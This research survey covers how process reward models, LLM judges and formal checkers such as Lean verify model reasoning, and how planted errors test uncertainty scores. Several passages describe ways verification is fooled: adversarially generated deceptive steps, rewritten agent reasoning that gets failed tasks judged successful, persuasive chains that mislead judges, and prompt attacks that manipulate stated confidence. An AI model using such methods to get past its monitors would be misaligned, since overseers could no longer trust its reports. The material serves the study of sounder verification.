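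This test used natural errors, but it is weaker evidence about confident wrong steps than the AUROC suggests. The judge was right about 77.4% of the steps, but would have been right about 88.8% if it had accepted all of them. Combined with its F1 score of 0.40, these figures imply roughly 220 false alarms and only about 40 missed errors. The AUROC therefore depends mostly on how well entropy detects false alarms. If all ten critiques missed the same error, entropy would be near zero, as it is when every sample repeats the same wrong answer.

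### Training on harder errors

Calibration and uncertainty change how a system uses a PRM's scores. Another approach is to train the PRM on errors that are hard to spot. Agrawal and colleagues do this in PRISM, their repair for overly lenient PRMs. Instead of learning from one step at a time, the PRM learns from pairs of steps that could follow the same partial solution, and training raises the score of the correct step above that of the wrong one:

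$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{correct}} - r_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts the difference between the scores into a probability. The human labels in PRM800K yielded about 26,000 pairs. To get more, the researchers used later steps from the same solution as wrong continuations, which brought the total to about 220,000.

On PRMBench, PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, which still leaves nearly half of them undetected. Most of the added examples are later steps that appear too early, rather than false statements, so they teach the PRM more about order and missing work than about false rules such as "the changes cancel".

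Juneja, Nathani and Wang train a PRM on errors made to deceive it. A language model, the generator, tries to change a correct step into a wrong one, and the PRM classifies the result. The generator gains a point when the PRM accepts a wrong step, gains nothing when the PRM catches it, and loses a point if the step is still correct. The PRM gains a point for a correct classification and loses one for a mistake. The two models take turns training, so the errors become subtler as the PRM improves. In a dice problem, the generator first miscounted the odd faces and later used a plain average of probabilities where a weighted average was needed.

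The researchers used the trained PRM to guide four language models on five mathematics benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest existing PRM, although averaging the individual results with equal weight for each benchmark gives about 2.3 points. The PRM also matched human labels on part of PRM800K better than the alternatives did. As a training reward for Gemma 3, it raised accuracy on MATH500 to 86.8%, versus 83.0% with the existing type of PRM.

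Of the repairs tested here, adversarial training targets confident wrong steps most directly. In one calculus problem, a solution cancelled a factor that was zero at the point in question and still reached the accepted answer. The adversarially trained PRM flagged the step, which the rival PRM missed. But the adversarially trained PRM missed errors where a solution applied a theorem without checking its conditions, such as using a convergence test for alternating series on a series that doesn't alternate. The claim that equal percentage changes cancel is a similar error, because it applies a rule that holds for equal dollar amounts but not for equal percentages. Juneja and colleagues suggest that the generator rarely produced errors of this kind, so the PRM had few examples to learn from.

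The labels are another weak point. A program labeled each altered step as right or wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. It could mislabel a false step that closely resembles the reference, and such steps are the most important ones for training the PRM.

Larger verifiers may reduce the problem without special training on deceptive errors. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter judge that estimates the probability that each step is correct. On ProcessBench, it did better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and its step probabilities had an AUROC of 0.972. With 100 labelled examples, its calibration error for steps fell from 0.073 to 0.011. The judge remained overconfident on hard mathematics problems and on code, where reading a program may miss a rare case that running it would reveal.

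## Language models and formal checkers as verifiers

A process reward model usually scores a step without giving a reason. A general language model can instead read the problem and a proposed solution, write its own analysis, and end with "correct" or "incorrect". Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, call a model used this way a generative verifier. On the price problem, the verifier might recompute both changes, get 75, and reject the chain that ends in 80, or it might repeat the claim that the changes cancel and accept the chain.

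Two rates describe how well a verifier works. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong solutions it rejects:

$$\mathrm{TPR} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{correct}), \qquad \mathrm{TNR} = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{wrong})$$

A verifier that accepts everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0. Confident wrong steps that fool a verifier lower its TNR.

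### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues used 15 models both to write solutions and to verify them, on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. They counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, even if the reasoning was flawed.

The TNR depended heavily on which model had written the solution. As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. The researchers compared the models only on problems they had all got wrong at least once, so the gap can't be explained by the stronger model failing on different problems. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern, so it can't be mainly due to mistakes that the two Qwen models might share.

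This is likely because strong models' errors are harder to notice. In the examples that Zhou and colleagues studied, weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models made a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. A separate language model that searched the solutions for surface-level errors found fewer in those written by stronger models. The wrong price chain resembles the strong models' errors because it is internally consistent.

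Verifiers accepted more of the correct solutions on easier problems, but the share of incorrect solutions they rejected (TNR) showed no clear trend with difficulty. In many cases the verifier solved the problem itself and compared answers. On hard problems its own solution was often wrong, and it then rejected a correct one. In the hard group, 39.1% of all rejections of correct solutions involved an error in the verifier's own solution. Solving the problem again also doesn't protect against a shared misconception, because a verifier that also treats the changes as cancelling will get 80 too.

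Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at verifying solutions, except on the hardest problems. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the true positive and true negative rates levelled off at about 0.65, however capable the verifier was.

### What a filter removes

Suppose a system discards every answer that the verifier rejects. If the generator is right with probability $p$, the share of errors among the accepted answers is

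$$\frac{(1-p)(1-\mathrm{TNR})}{p\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)(1-\mathrm{TNR})}$$

The table applies this formula to invented generators, with the two measured values of TNR and an assumed TPR of 0.95:

| Generator's accuracy | TNR | Answers accepted | Errors before filtering | Errors after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.68 | 69.8% | 40% | 18.3% |
| 90% | 0.68 | 88.7% | 10% | 3.6% |
| 90% | 0.17 | 93.8% | 10% | 8.8% |

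The last row is the realistic case for a strong generator. Of every 1,000 answers, 900 are correct, and the verifier accepts 855 of them. It also accepts 83 of the 100 wrong ones. Errors therefore make up 8.8% of the 938 accepted answers, only slightly below the 10% error rate without the verifier.

The rejections are not much use as warnings either. The verifier rejects 62 answers, but 45 of them (73%) are correct. A person who reviewed only the rejected answers would still miss most of the errors, because the verifier accepted them.

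Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they filtered real solutions. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o reduced the accuracy gap between a 9-billion- and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 10.3 points to 2.5. The filter helped the weaker model more because its errors were easier to catch. For the strongest generators, filtering raised accuracy by at most about 10 points, and GPT-4o did little better than a 7-billion-parameter verifier.

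### Verifying proofs from frontier models

Final answers are easy to mark, but a proof has to be checked step by step. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then among the strongest models, to 80 recent olympiad problems. Most of the problems asked for a proof or another open-ended response. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. The errors occurred naturally, and many are subtle.

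The researchers then tested 29 verifiers. These are the results for some of them:

| Verifier | Sound steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Faulty solutions with the first error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 97.5% | 52.3% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 12.0% |
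| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 87.1% | 28.0% | 25.6% |

The weaker verifiers did badly because they accepted almost everything. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B accepted more of the sound steps than GPT-5 did, so they would have ranked above it in a test that used only correct solutions.

The scores in the middle column are slightly lower than they might otherwise be because Pandit and colleagues counted a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier error, so a verifier that missed one early mistake could be penalized several times. The last column doesn't have this problem, and its scores are even lower. GPT-5 did much better on whole solutions. It found fault with 93.7% of the flawed ones, though not always in the right place, and wrongly rejected 14.3% of the sound ones.

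In the examples that Pandit and colleagues inspected, the steps that verifiers mistakenly accepted often lacked justification. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input, and a 36-billion-parameter verifier passed the step without mentioning the gap. The claim that equal percentage changes cancel has the same weakness, because the chain includes no test of it.

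More computation helped when the verifier used it for one long analysis. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the score of the open model gpt-oss-120B, measured as the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR on a scale of 0 to 100, from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 short analyses from the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought no meaningful gain. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier has to check a proof step by step, so several short analyses can't replace a long one. As with repeated answers to a question, voting also can't correct an error that every sample misses.

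They also conclude that verifying is easier than solving. When each of the three frontier models checked its own solutions, the share of steps it labelled correctly was generally higher than the share it had got right. But this comparison favours verification, because a verifier that marks every step as correct will be right about all the correct steps, and so match the solving rate without checking anything.

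All of these verifiers date from 2025 or earlier. Current models are much better at mathematics, which should make them better verifiers but should also make the errors in their proofs harder to find. The TNR for a current verifier reading a current model's proofs could therefore be higher or lower than these figures.

### When the judge sees the reasoning chain

A verifier can judge the answer alone or read the reasoning as well. The reasoning should help, but if it is fluent it might also persuade the verifier that a wrong answer is right. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compared the two settings. Its LLM judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise.

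The table shows what happened on short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. It gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted, calculated from the paper's figures, which are shares of all answers:

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers, no chain | Qwen3-8B's answers, with chain | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, no chain | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 92% | 34% | 98% |
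| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Weak judges accepted more wrong answers when given the reasoning chain, whichever model had written it. Among strong judges given chains from Qwen3-8B, a small model, GPT-4o barely changed, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught many more errors. Part of this increase came from rejecting more answers in general, since Claude also rejected 44% of the correct answers, up from 9%. Its verdicts still became more accurate overall because most of Qwen's answers were wrong.

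With chains from DeepSeek-V3.1, every judge accepted far more wrong answers. Claude accepted 63% of the wrong answers and 78% of the correct ones, so its verdict did little to distinguish them. The chains must have caused the change, because the same judges had rejected most of these wrong answers when they saw them without the chains.

Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's chains look plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. Hedging may also play a part. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-8B writes "I believe" and "I think" before giving a wrong name, and a capable judge could take such phrases as signs of doubt. A chain without them would give the judge less evidence.

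Hiding the chain is not a general solution. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o rejected about a third of DeepSeek's correct answers when it saw no chain, but only 2% when it did. The judges had to give their verdicts before analysing the problem themselves, so they could not work through the calculation when the chain was hidden. The experiment therefore did not test generative verifiers, which might resist a persuasive chain better.

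To find out which features of a chain affect a judge's verdict, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Inserting them at the start of Qwen3-8B's chains lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6% to 18.4%. Since 44.8% of the answers were correct, GPT-4o must have rejected more than half of the correct ones. Inserting the same sentences at the end lowered the rate only to 39.2%. Replacing the true sentences with false ones usually lowered acceptance a little further.

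The inserted sentences are fluent, so "coherence" describes what they disrupt better than "fluency", the term Tu and colleagues use for this effect. The judges reacted strongly to text that had no bearing on the answer, so they can accept a coherent chain for reasons unrelated to whether it is true.

### How judges explain a mistaken acceptance

A generative verifier's analysis might reveal that its verdict is unreliable. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, looked at the wording of such analyses. They took 450 chains in which human labellers had approved every step, and had a language model replace one step in each with a plausible but illogical version. Three judges then read the chain up to that step and decided whether it followed. As a control, they also judged the original steps:

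| Judge | Altered steps accepted | Original steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.3% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.3% | 29.6% |
| o4-mini | 8.0% | 10.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 missed the fewest errors but rejected almost 30% of the sound steps. Judging a full chain without being told where to look was harder. The judges identified the exact step that had been altered in 56% to 68% of chains, and they reported an error in 40% to 55% of the chains that had none.

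When o4-mini caught an altered step, its analysis used phrases such as "does not follow" or "contradicts prior context". When it accepted one, it wrote that the step "directly follows" or was "a valid next step". Mittal and Arike take this as a sign that the judge relied on plausibility instead of checking. But a judge that accepts a step will use words of acceptance whether or not it has checked. They don't report a comparison between the wording of mistaken and correct acceptances, so there is no evidence yet that the wording adds any information to the verdict.

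The altered steps that o4-mini missed contained fewer mathematical symbols and more procedural words such as "let", "substitute" and "cancel". The judge can compare a formula directly with earlier steps, but it has to interpret a sentence like "the changes cancel" first. This evidence is thin because o4-mini missed only about 36 steps.

Judges were also poor at noticing missing steps. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle part of each chain, the judges still rated its completeness at about 3 out of 4 on average. The reference score, which GPT-4.1 assigned after seeing the deleted steps, was 2.2.

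These weaknesses get worse when someone deliberately rewrites the reasoning. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) changed the written reasoning of web-browsing agents but not their actions, and this made judges accept more failed tasks as successful.

### Checks that don't depend on the prose

Some checks give the same result however confidently a chain of reasoning is written. The simplest is exact calculation. A calculator given 80 × 1.25 × 0.75 returns 75 regardless of the surrounding text. Running a program against tests is a similar check for code, because the tests compare what the program does with what it should do and don't use the explanation that came with it.

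Both checks have limits. A test covers only the inputs that someone chose. For example, a program that always returns the original price passes a test with changes of 0% but fails one with changes of 25%. A calculator evaluates whatever expression it is given, so it doesn't catch a false step made in translating the problem into that expression. If a model turns the price problem into 80 × (1 + 0.25 − 0.25), the calculator returns exactly 80.

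A proof assistant extends exact checking from numbers to general arguments. Lean is the one that mathematicians use most, according to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*. It is a programming language in which people or models write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Mathlib is its shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. The correct price calculation takes one line:

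```
example : (80 : ℚ) * (1 + 1/4) * (1 - 1/4) = 75 := by norm_num
```

The part before `:=` is the statement, and `norm_num` is a command that builds a proof by arithmetic. If the statement ended in 80 instead of 75, Lean would reject it. Lean accepts a finished proof only if a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic, a few basic assumptions (axioms), or results already proved.

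Unlike a language model, a formal checker rejects essentially every invalid proof, but it also fails to accept many correct solutions because no one has managed to translate them or fill in every detail. Suppose the generator is 90% accurate, formal checking succeeds for 30% of its correct solutions, and translation errors let through 1% of the wrong ones. The filtering formula then gives an error rate of about 0.4% among accepted answers, compared with 8.8% for the language model verifier. But the system accepts only 27% of all answers and leaves the rest unresolved, since a failed formal check is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

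### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

A recent proof shows how far this kind of checking can go. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero. It states that, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, they all lie on one line in the complex plane:

$$\zeta(s) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

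On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release consisted of a short note and the Lean code, with no paper. The code runs to about 17 million lines, far too many for a person to review. Since the release contained almost no prose, fluent writing could not have made the proof more convincing.

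The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. The statement sets out four conditions and how the proof met each one:

1. **The formal statement is right.** Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and produced the same file.
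3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge proved with Mathlib's definition and found them identical.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Individual mathematicians also ran their own checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed the kernel and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean lets an author assume a result instead of proving it, so an extra axiom could hide the difficult part of a proof. A second, independently written kernel checked the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results that the theorems rely on.

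Several checkers are better than one because any checker can have bugs. In 2026, AI models found bugs in Lean's kernel that could have let it accept a false proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that separately written checkers guard against this, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Breitner also created a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. That guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and de Moura (2026) adds in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the software used to compile and run con-leche could still have bugs. A translation into the programming language Rust reduces that risk.

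Two proof checkers are more independent than two language models, which may have learned the same mistake. The checkers could both accept the same invalid proof only if their programmers made matching errors and the proof happened to trigger them.

The human-readable explanation has lagged behind the Lean proof. Rubinstein's working draft of November 22, written with the help of AI models, was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. These gaps don't weaken the Lean proof itself. Ordinary reasoning chains, by contrast, usually give a reader a complete and convincing explanation without any proof that it is right.

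### Whether the formal statement means what was intended

A formal checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people think it does. If a formal statement named `RiemannHypothesis` covered only zeros within 100 units of the real axis, a proof of it would pass the checker, but mathematicians settled that case by calculation long ago. Someone still has to read the definitions and compare them with the mathematics.

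This was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement is short. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added it to Mathlib before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the definition to make the proof easier. Formal checking reduced what human readers had to check from 17 million lines to one statement and the definitions behind it.

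Other AI-written proofs have not received such thorough checks. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, examines what that code proves. For around 38 of the 290 results that came with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code proved more than that, but someone who saw only that the code compiled could easily have assumed it proved the main result.

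Three of the papers in the same release that had no Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. A sign error does not make a written proof less fluent, but Lean's kernel would reject a proof that depended on it.

Everyday reasoning chains are harder to check formally than a famous conjecture because each new question needs its own formal statement, usually with no library definition to compare it with and no experts to examine it. A language model would have to write most of these statements, and perhaps another would check them against the original questions. A confident misreading in the chain could then carry over into the formal statement, as in the expression 80 × (1 + 0.25 − 0.25). Checking the statement is still a narrower task than judging a whole chain, because the reader only has to compare one statement with one question, and the kernel checks the steps in between.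 Many questions have no practical formal version, including most of the factual ones on which DeepSeek's chains misled every judge.

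## Planted errors and deliberate manipulation of confidence

Most everyday reasoning never reaches a formal checker, so researchers who study natural errors need people or other models to find them. Planting an error avoids this, because the tester already knows which step is wrong. For an uncertainty score $U$, the effect of an error such as 105 in place of 100 in the price chain is

$$\Delta = U(\text{chain with the error}) - U(\text{same chain without it})$$

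The score gives a warning only if $\Delta$ is positive. Both chains solve the same problem, so the problem's difficulty can't explain the difference. A score can look good on natural errors just because hard problems produce both more mistakes and more uncertainty.

Planted errors can be easier or harder to detect than natural ones. A score that covers the inserted words could catch "105" because the model would hardly ever write it. Scoring only the text the model writes afterwards removes this advantage, but "105" still conflicts with a sum the model can do, which may not be true of a mistake it makes unprompted. Planted errors can be harder to detect because many natural errors happen where the model was already unsure, and token entropy can register that uncertainty, which is absent when an error is planted. A score can therefore do well on one kind of error and badly on the other.

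### A probe that detects planted errors

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* applies this design to 1,400 arithmetic solutions. A program generated 500 problems from 12 templates, covering topics such as percentages, rates and compound interest, and computed every intermediate value exactly. It left 500 solutions correct and planted an error in the first, second or third step of the other 900, then recalculated the later steps from the wrong value. There were five types of error:

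- a result that is too large by one
- the wrong operation, such as adding instead of multiplying
- the wrong unit, such as hours instead of minutes
- a result ten times too large
- the wrong part of a percentage, such as 75% instead of 25%

The researchers tested five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, counting Qwen3-4B with thinking mode off and on as two models. They computed six scores, including three versions of entropy, from the token probabilities in the text each model wrote after the planted step. They also trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, to tell solutions with a planted error from correct ones.

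The table gives AUROC values. The last column tests whether the same probe predicts that a planted error will make the final answer wrong:

| Model | Best token-probability score, detecting the error | Probe, detecting the error | Probe, predicting a failed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.574 | 0.985 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.622 | 0.997 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.587 | 0.994 | 0.51 |
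| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 0.637 | 0.993 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 0.694 | 0.989 | 0.50 |

Some of the token-probability scores were misleading. With thinking on, the highest entropy in Qwen3's text had an AUROC of 0.308, so it was usually lower when the solution contained an error. For both Llama models, the same score had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 in both tests, which suggests that the recorded value never varied, perhaps because of a measurement fault.

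Stated confidence did no better. When the researchers asked models for a confidence score, the scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, with indistinguishable error rates at each. The models without thinking never hedged in their written replies. Theron found confidence similarly unhelpful for natural errors.

The probe might have succeeded by recognising the templates or the look of the wrong numbers, so the researchers ran two checks. Holding out whole problems during training changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. When they trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth, the AUROC was between 0.916 and 1. Results that were too large by one were usually the hardest to detect.

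Another of their results suggests that surface features still helped. A probe on the average of the token embeddings, the model's input before any processing, reached an AUROC of about 0.91. The network had not yet compared the steps with each other, so much of the difference between correct and altered solutions must lie in the words and digits themselves. The held-out error types make it unlikely that the probe only memorised particular wrong values, but they don't rule out cues that several types share, such as unusual numbers. The experiment also included no natural errors, so it doesn't show that the probe would detect an error like "the changes cancel".

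### Detecting an error without predicting its effect

The probe flagged nearly every planted error, harmful or not, which may explain why it predicted failure at about chance level (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53). But the test of failure was too weak to show that hidden states contain no information about which errors are harmful.

Without a planted error, the instruction-tuned models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems. The percentages are consistent with a set of 86 problems, of which Qwen3-4B with thinking off would have solved 25 without the error and 24 with it. A failure is defined as a problem that the model solves without the planted error and gets wrong with it, so this model could have had at most 25 failures. With so few cases, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.6 could easily score 0.5.

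The definition also counts a problem as a non-failure if the model gets it wrong both with and without the planted error, which was the most common outcome. A probe that accurately predicted wrong answers would therefore get little credit in this test.

Turning on Qwen3's thinking mode reduced accuracy from 27.9% to 1.2% after a planted error, but also from 29.1% to 12.8% without one. Replies after a planted error averaged 90 tokens, whereas Althoubi's larger Qwen3 models wrote about 6,300 in the same mode on other problems. The model may have run out of tokens before it could answer, so these results are poor evidence that reasoning makes planted errors more harmful.

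The researchers also tried three responses to an alarm from the probe. This table adds up their results for 65 solutions with planted errors, continued by Qwen2.5-3B:

| Response to an alarm | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Generate the previous step again | 21 | 16 |
| Sample four versions of the next step and keep the one the probe rates best | 4 | 1 |

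Sampling several versions was the safest option. On Llama-3.1-8B it corrected four answers without spoiling any, but it took about ten times as much computation. Regenerating the previous step corrected seven answers and spoiled one when the error was a wrong unit, but corrected two and spoiled four when it was a wrong percentage. The best response may therefore depend on the type of error, but each type had only 9 to 16 examples.

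Regenerating the step cut the share of solutions that triggered the probe from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy did not rise in proportion. The researchers therefore claim only that hidden states contain information about the error, not that the model uses it when it answers. To test whether it does, they would have to change the hidden states directly and measure the effect on the answer.

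### When a model ignores, corrects or follows a wrong step

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took a model's correct multi-step solutions, planted an error in one step, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The model could ignore the error and still reach the right answer, point it out and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

They tested three models on GSM8K, on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the share of continuations that followed the planted error:

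| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed planted errors more often on benchmarks where their normal accuracy was lower. Gemma's normal accuracy was 86.5% on GSM8K, 74.8% on MMLU and 57.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. The DeepSeek model, which was trained in long reasoning, followed fewer errors overall. The rates of following errors on BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high, because the automatic scoring marked some right answers as wrong. In a random sample of Gemma's continuations on that benchmark, human annotators found that 24% followed the error, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The annotators' rate was still higher than the rates they found for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%).

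Confident wording had less effect than the difficulty of the task. Jia and Mu inserted five kinds of false statement, including a wrong answer asserted with complete certainty, bad analogies and reversed conclusions. On BIG-Bench Hard, all five led Gemma to a wrong answer at similar rates, between 32% and 44%. On GSM8K, the rates were between 5% and 8%.

Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to task difficulty and only 0.8% to whether the planted error was a false statement or a changed number. These figures probably understate the importance of the error type. On the hardest arithmetic task, Gemma ended with a wrong answer 64.5% of the time after a changed number but only 18.6% of the time after a false statement. This task is the only one in its difficulty category, and most of its planted errors were changed numbers, so part of the effect attributed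 to difficulty may come from the error type.

The position of a changed number mattered more than its size, which had little effect. Early errors led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases, and late errors in 22.5%.

The split between ignored and corrected errors is much less certain. A language model assigned these labels, and it labelled between 4% and 89% of these continuations as ignoring the error, depending on how Jia and Mu worded its instructions. Under their main labels, 27% of all continuations were corrections, but human annotators judged that the model had ignored the error in many of these.

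How to judge an uncertainty score depends on which of these outcomes occurs. If the price chain gives 105 but the model ignores it and answers 75, low uncertainty about the final answer is justified, even though a score for the individual step should rise. A final-answer score is fooled only when the model follows the error and the score stays low. A test that pools all three outcomes will count some justified confidence as failure.

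Jia and Mu also trained probes to predict whether Gemma would follow a planted error, and a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.78. The probes in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* performed near chance, but they were trained to detect the error rather than to predict whether the model would follow it. The linear probe may have reached 0.78 partly by recognising the benchmark, since Gemma followed errors ten times as often on BIG-Bench Hard as on GSM8K. The probes were less useful for controlling the outcome, as pushing hidden states along the directions they had found changed at most 14 of 57 cases in which the model followed the error.

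### Recognising a bad chain and recovering from it

A whole wrong chain is harder to escape than a single wrong step. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested this with five reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used four kinds of inserted text:

- **Uninformative:** rambling with no content specific to the problem.
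- **Irrelevant:** reasoning about a completely different question.
- **Misdirecting:** reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question.
- **Incorrect:** an attempt at the right question that ends in a wrong answer.

The incorrect chains came from a smaller model in the same family, so their errors occurred naturally, although the tested models had not made them.

In the first test, the models judged whether a given chain was helpful. Most recognised the uninformative and irrelevant chains easily, and larger models generally did better. All struggled with incorrect chains, and judging such a chain was harder than solving the same problem from scratch.

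In the second test, the researchers placed the same text at the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue. Without any inserted text, every model's average accuracy was above 70%. Every kind of insertion lowered it, in the worst case by 92% of its original value. The models did badly even with irrelevant chains, which they had recognised almost perfectly when asked. A model's good score for judging chains from outside is therefore weak evidence that it will notice the same problem while it reasons.

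Larger models were not better at recovering from irrelevant reasoning. When the researchers inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant chain of reasoning, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. In two other model families, larger models also did no better, or did worse. These results apply to irrelevant text, so they don't show that larger models are worse at recovering from plausible mistakes in reasoning about the right problem.

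The failures also show why written expressions of doubt are a poor warning. Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model. In 29 of them, the model stopped at least once to reconsider, with phrases such as "wait", but it checked details within the irrelevant reasoning and never noticed that it was solving the wrong problem.

A general instruction to find and correct mistakes changed accuracy by at most 5 percentage points in either direction. Adding "But wait, let me think again" directly after an inserted chain raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect chains and complete misdirecting ones, but to at most about half its normal level. These chains already contained a final answer, so the models had to abandon a finished solution, whereas the models Jia and Mu tested only had to get past one bad step.

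### Attacks on the score itself

Researchers plant errors in the reasoning to test whether a score responds. An attacker can also target the score directly, as in the searches for text that raised the scores of process reward models. Lowering the uncertainty on wrong answers lets errors go unflagged, while raising it on correct answers wastes human attention or computation and may lead people to ignore the warnings.

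Adding an instruction to the prompt requires the least access of any attack. An attacker needs only to control part of the prompt, though searching for a better instruction also takes repeated queries. Bakman and colleagues compared instructions to sound confident with ordinary disturbances on 1,000 trivia questions and 1,000 mathematics problems. Typing errors barely affected most of the 19 uncertainty scores. Earlier questions in the same conversation also had little effect, and sometimes improved the scores. The instructions to sound confident did more damage because they push the model's output in one direction.

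Bakman and colleagues report that the confident instructions reduced the scores' ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. They don't report that the instructions reversed the ranking, which would have required pushing most wrong answers above most right ones.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested attacks on the confidence that language models state in their replies. The attacks need only those replies, so they work on models whose internals are secret. Some make small changes to a question, such as typing errors or synonyms, and keep the ones that lower the stated confidence. Others search for text that lowers confidence on many questions when added to the prompt.

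The attacks reduced average stated confidence by up to 30%. They also changed the model's answers, in some settings on every question it had originally answered correctly. Most of the defences that Obadinma and Zhu tried either failed or made things worse. Typing errors were harmful in their attacks but not in Bakman and colleagues' tests, probably because Obadinma and Zhu used a search to select errors for their effect. Robustness to random noise is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who can try many versions.

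These attacks aimed to lower confidence, so they show that someone can make a model look less reliable than it is. When an attack also made a right answer wrong, the lower confidence was an appropriate warning. An attack that made the answer wrong while keeping confidence high would be more dangerous.

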